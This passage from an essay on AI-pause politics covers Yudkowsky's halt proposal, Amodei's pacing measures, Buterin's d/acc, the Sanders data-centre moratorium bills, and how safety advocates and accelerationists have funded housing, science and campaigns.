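The post conflicts with the simple version of the safety reply, in which Yudkowsky wants everything except AGI to go faster. In 2013 he hesitated to publish his ideas for raising growth, such as a national network of robotic electric cars, in case somebody adopted them. A critic could fairly call that decelerationist. But his reasons had nothing in common with degrowth. AI aside, he still thought growth was excellent, and he did not recommend a campaign to slow the economy.

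The two positions are consistent if AGI is stopped directly. Under an effective treaty, more electricity and better factories would not bring AGI closer, so Yudkowsky could welcome them without reservation. Without a treaty, the 2013 argument still applies, but more strongly to some technologies than to others. Cheap power and better chips help AI developers directly, while new housing and cancer drugs help them very little.

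### Who would enforce a halt

In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. Under his proposal, they would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

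That September, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, another contributor, thought an indefinite pause was a real possibility and would be much worse than a brief one.

Defenders of a halt compare it to nuclear arms control. Countries can only enrich uranium at specialised plants, so inspectors don't search every home for it. Advanced AI has similar choke points. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI processors. The largest training sites use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide.

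Arms control is a better comparison for a pause of a few years than for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky himself said that the limit on computing power would have to keep falling, because researchers find ways to train the same system with less. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about ten within a decade, and ten chips take up little more than one large server. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start near that level, suggesting that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Few households own that much computing power, so this is still a long way from a police state. But a regime that lasted for decades would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, or restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, and either would bring it closer to what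 Belrose feared.

A voluntary slowdown needs no police enforcement, but competition works against it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) expresses hopes as high as any accelerationist's, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House objected.

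Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to improve the finished model's security and alignment, and that no incident prompted it. He called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

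The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is small largely because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. It also measures only time, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment work, which could reduce the danger even if the capabilities arrived only days later.

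Another measure from Amodei may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from improving its successors faster than people can follow. Lifland estimated how such waits would affect the automation of work, and Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

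| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The waits gain so little time because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was harsher. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and after reading about the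 14 days he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how far they could slow down alone without losing the lead. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would require slowing down for many years, and so probably an agreement with China. Lifland proposes pausing AI research at once, negotiating, and resuming as slowly as the race allows if the talks fail. Little changes when only one company stops a training run, but that isn't evidence about whether such an agreement would work.

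### Buterin's third position

Buterin's d/acc is a proposal about which technologies should come first, rather than how fast technology as a whole should go. In a November 2023 essay, he argued for speeding up those that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections spreading indoors, and software that is hard to hack. Governments can support this work, but it can go ahead without a treaty. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, promoted a programme for founders of defensive start-ups alongside its interview with Buterin. The programme covered founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

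The case for d/acc is partly political. Buterin thinks that easily defended places tend to become free and open, as island trading powers did, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Better defences might therefore make the whole world freer and more open.

It is less clear that defence can keep up with superintelligence. An air filter works against a virus whether a person or a machine designed the virus, but a superintelligence could look for a method of attack that nobody had prepared for. In January 2025 Buterin allowed for this by describing a last resort for a crisis, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would cover all the machines or none, so no country could exempt its own. This control would still be global,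 but it would be temporary and limited to industrial hardware.

Buterin and Verdon debated their programmes in March 2026 on a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The recording, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), is 98 minutes long, and about eight of those minutes are on whether AI should be slowed down. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, Buterin said that he doesn't oppose AGI but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. By the break-even figure used earlier, a four-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about three percentage points to be worthwhile.

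*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article about the exchange, describes Verdon as believing that fast, competitive progress spreads power more effectively than any safeguard, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. This argument is about who ends up controlling AI and doesn't address whether reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four. The article also attributes to e/acc the point that decentralised software can't do much about AI while a handful of companies control the chips. That is a fair criticism of d/acc, but the same concentration would make a pause enforceable.

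Buterin was less sure that anyone could bring the delay about, and questioned whether humanity is really able to choose the eight-year path.

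## What each side has backed in practice

People who say they want faster progress everywhere except in AGI can show that they mean it by what they fund and campaign for. Their grants and campaigns also show which goals they put first, and are easier to check than Mowshowitz's percentiles. This record helps assess the accusation that safety advocates oppose growth as such, because that accusation is about their motives. It can't settle whether AGI deserves an exception, because sincere people can be wrong about that.

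### Money for housing, science and shipping

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. It has also funded housing reform since 2015, seven years before e/acc began. Berger and Reid (2025) report in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* that it had granted almost $27 million for housing and, since 2021, more than $20 million for speeding up science and technology. Much of the housing money supported the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. One recipient, Open New York, helped pass a zoning reform that city planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years.

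Coefficient Giving's new fund will spend at least $120 million over three years. That is about $40 million a year, nearly as much as the organisation had given to both causes in the previous decade. *Abundance and Growth* adds energy and clinical trial reform to the fund's causes, which now cover most of the fields that safety writers say they want to speed up.

This is strong evidence about one institution but weaker evidence about people who fear AI in general. Coefficient Giving handles AI risk in a separate programme, and the people who run its housing grants may care only about housing. Half of the $120 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving. The rest came from other donors, including Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who may not share Coefficient Giving's worries about AI.

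Mowshowitz's own effort is far smaller. He founded Balsa Research, which works mainly on the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for vessels built in the United States and owned and crewed by Americans. Only 93 ships qualify. According to Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025), the group spent about $143,000 in 2025, less than the Coefficient fund plans to spend in a day and a half. It spent $87,000 on wages for two part-time staff and $45,000 on research grants, and paid Mowshowitz nothing.

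That year Balsa also argued at a public hearing against a plan to put similar restrictions on up to 20% of American exports by sea. The government dropped almost all of the plan. Balsa claims part of the credit, but that is hard to check. Balsa's work on housing and environmental review is still only planned. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could kill everyone, writes about AI constantly and advises Balsa very part-time.

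Scott Wiener, a California state senator, is a better-known example. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes him as one of the American politicians most closely identified with AI risk, because of a safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024. He is also among the state's leading advocates of denser housing, and wrote the 2025 law that allows apartment buildings near major public transport stops.

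### The fight over data centres

Safety advocates can support housing without weakening their campaign against AGI. Data centres are a harder test. AI companies need them and the public dislikes them, so anyone who wanted to slow AI by any available means would join the campaign to block them. But believing that local objections have already done great damage to housing and energy is a reason not to join.

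The campaign began outside AI safety, when the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national halt to data center construction in October 2025. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, more than 200 groups took the demand to Congress that December, citing electricity bills and the climate. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was the first lawmaker to back them. When Denver announced a moratorium in February 2026, Sanders's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* still began with land, water and the cost of electricity.

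On 25 March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. The ban would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. Existing data centres could keep operating, and companies could keep training new models in them.

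Congress could end the moratorium only by passing laws that met all of the conditions below and expressly lifted it.

| Concern | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | The federal government approves AI products before release, checking for threats to health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and AI companies share their wealth with the public |
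| Power and environment | New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local control and labour | Communities can reject a data centre, governments don't subsidise it, and it creates union jobs |

Only the first row concerns dangerous AI, and it also covers ordinary consumer harms. The bill's opening findings quote warnings from industry leaders and experts, mostly about jobs but including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes us out. They also list earlier calls for regulation or a pause. One finding mentions electricity, and none mentions water. So Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez justified the bill mainly by job losses and AI danger, but its conditions are mostly about labour and local effects.

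The bill would also ban the export of chips and computers for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws today, so at first the ban would cover most of the world. The export ban makes the bill a much more serious way to slow AI, because otherwise companies could build abroad.

The bill still fits the AGI exception poorly. Safe, useful AI systems would need new data centres as much as dangerous ones, and many sites above 20 megawatts are used for other work. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who shares many of Sanders's concerns, notes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, with the rest including online banking, shopping and video. The bill would also give communities the kind of veto that housing reformers have spent years trying to weaken. Accelerationists who warn that rules written for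 dangerous AI will slow everything else can cite the bill as a strong example.

Congress is unlikely to pass the moratorium bill soon. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June, but Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that it has little support, partly because members of both parties fear losing ground to China.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that, according to Sanders's office, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also require the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill is far closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, because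 it targets the technology they fear rather than data centers.

Opponents of data centres have had more success locally. In March, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums and 12 states considering them (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). According to figures from the news site Heatmap, cited by Understanding AI, developers cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, and about 40% of the projects that met such opposition were cancelled. By August, New York had begun a one-year pause on permits for the largest sites, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had frozen approvals for connecting data centres to the grid until the state finished an audit (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026). In a July poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community.

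### Safety advocates on both sides

Mowshowitz wants more data centres in the United States. In *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* (2026), he argues that they are valuable, that companies can solve the real local problems, and that fear about water use is "a classic moral panic". He respects some of the safety advocates who support the opposition but thinks they are "wrong even on their own terms". If Americans block construction, he expects the chips to go to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where he thinks they would be more dangerous.

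That last argument is about safety, so it doesn't show support for building in general. But Mowshowitz also complains that Americans now oppose transmission lines, which he considers almost entirely harmless, about as much as they oppose coal plants. If he only wanted to keep electricity from AI, he would have no reason to object to that opposition.

Andy Masley, an effective altruist who has spent much of the past two years correcting claims about AI's use of water and energy, reaches a similar view with less confidence. Masley cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. The most advanced training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and as far as Masley knows, no local ban has stopped any of them. Bans might therefore make AI slower and more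 expensive for ordinary users while the dangerous work continued. Masley also worries that a politician who supports a moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI, and that voters will see less need for rules on the models themselves.

But Masley makes one exception, for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be reasonable policy. The Sanders bill includes both measures, but its other conditions go well beyond what he asks for.

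In March, some safety advocates on LessWrong worried that people would associate warnings about superintelligence with weak environmental claims and left-wing populism, which would make a treaty harder to win. The complaint about water, for example, is weak because data centres use little of it compared with farms or factories, yet Understanding AI reports that almost two-thirds of the speakers at a hearing in Howell Township, Michigan, raised it. Electricity is a fairer complaint, because customers sometimes pay for the new infrastructure. Purser likewise thinks that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing cause just when it needs Republican support.

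Whether the alliance would help depends partly on why people oppose data centres, which Masley and Mowshowitz disagree about. Masley thinks the polls show that opponents are mostly sincere in their complaints about local effects, and that few share AI safety concerns. Mowshowitz thinks they mainly dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then use whatever argument is available. If Masley is right, many opponents will stop campaigning once the developer withdraws.

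Other safety advocates were pleased to have Sanders's support. On 21 March about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Soares spoke there, and the lead organiser, Michaël Trazzi, and others said several times that they were excited to "have Bernie on our side". Sanders had not yet announced the bill, although he had been calling for a moratorium for three months. The protesters instead wanted AI companies to commit to pausing if their competitors paused too. According to Purser, Sanders has also discussed AI with Yudkowsky, but that does not amount to an endorsement, and Yudkowsky's own proposal concerns training runs everywhere rather than construction in one country.

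The best defence of the bill came from a reader of Purser's article, who wrote on Asterisk that, with the export ban included, it was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that the bill would slow AI at least a little if it could pass, but objected to using America's power over the chip supply to press labour and environmental demands. Another reader defended the bill as a way to build a coalition, pointing out that the YIMBY movement brings together libertarians who care about property rights and socialists who care about rents. Sanders's September announcement weakens the first defence, since there is now a proposal for an actual pause.

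Buterin rejected the moratorium idea in December 2025, when Sanders first raised it. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he wanted governments and engineers to prepare his last-resort cut in computing power instead of slowing AI straight away. He also wanted to treat giant data centres differently from small or decentralised systems. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI* quotes his earlier argument for waiting, that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of ordinary work. On this view, pausing too early wastes time that people would use far better in a crisis. An obvious weakness of the plan is that somebody has to recognise the crisis before it is too late to act.

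*Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a 2026 LessWrong post, could give accelerationists some support for their suspicions. The writer doesn't consider a data-centre moratorium good policy but would tolerate parts of one to strengthen the anti-AI bloc. For example, a county's ban might include a clause against untested AI models, even if the county had no power to enforce it. One reader replied that local opponents win when a data centre moves elsewhere, but people who fear extinction gain nothing, and are worse off if it moves beyond the reach of American law.

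The post shows that some people who support growth will give it up to slow AI. But safety advocates argued about this moratorium, and they would have had little reason to if they were united by hostility to technology.

### The accelerationists' own record

Accelerationists want growth in every field, so they can be judged the same way. E/acc is a loose online movement with no budget, and Verdon's company makes AI hardware. Andreessen and his firm have a much longer record.

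In his 2020 essay *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen complained that American cities don't build enough housing. Two years later, The Atlantic reported that he and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, had written to the town of Atherton, California, to oppose zoning for multi-family homes. They said the zoning would massively reduce the value of their home and add noise and traffic. Someone who did this while calling other people decels would deserve some teasing, but many people support housing in general and oppose it nearby, and the letter doesn't weaken Andreessen's arguments about AI.

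His firm's investments look better. In 2022 a16z put about $350 million into Flow, a rental housing company, and the next year it led a funding round for Radiant, which is developing small portable nuclear reactors. It also has large funds for biotechnology. The firm invests for profit rather than as charity, but that doesn't make a reactor less useful.

The firm's election money has gone to narrower causes. Leading the Future, the pro-AI campaign group that a16z helps to fund, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, close to the whole three-year budget of Coefficient Giving's growth fund. The firm is also a major donor to Fairshake, a similar group for cryptocurrency. a16z has invested heavily in both industries. Housing and nuclear power haven't received the same political effort, though that doesn't show that the firm's partners are insincere about them.

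Safety advocates also focus their election spending mainly on AI, and they don't always back the left. Understanding AI reports that in a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a political group led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly defeated a challenger endorsed by Sanders.
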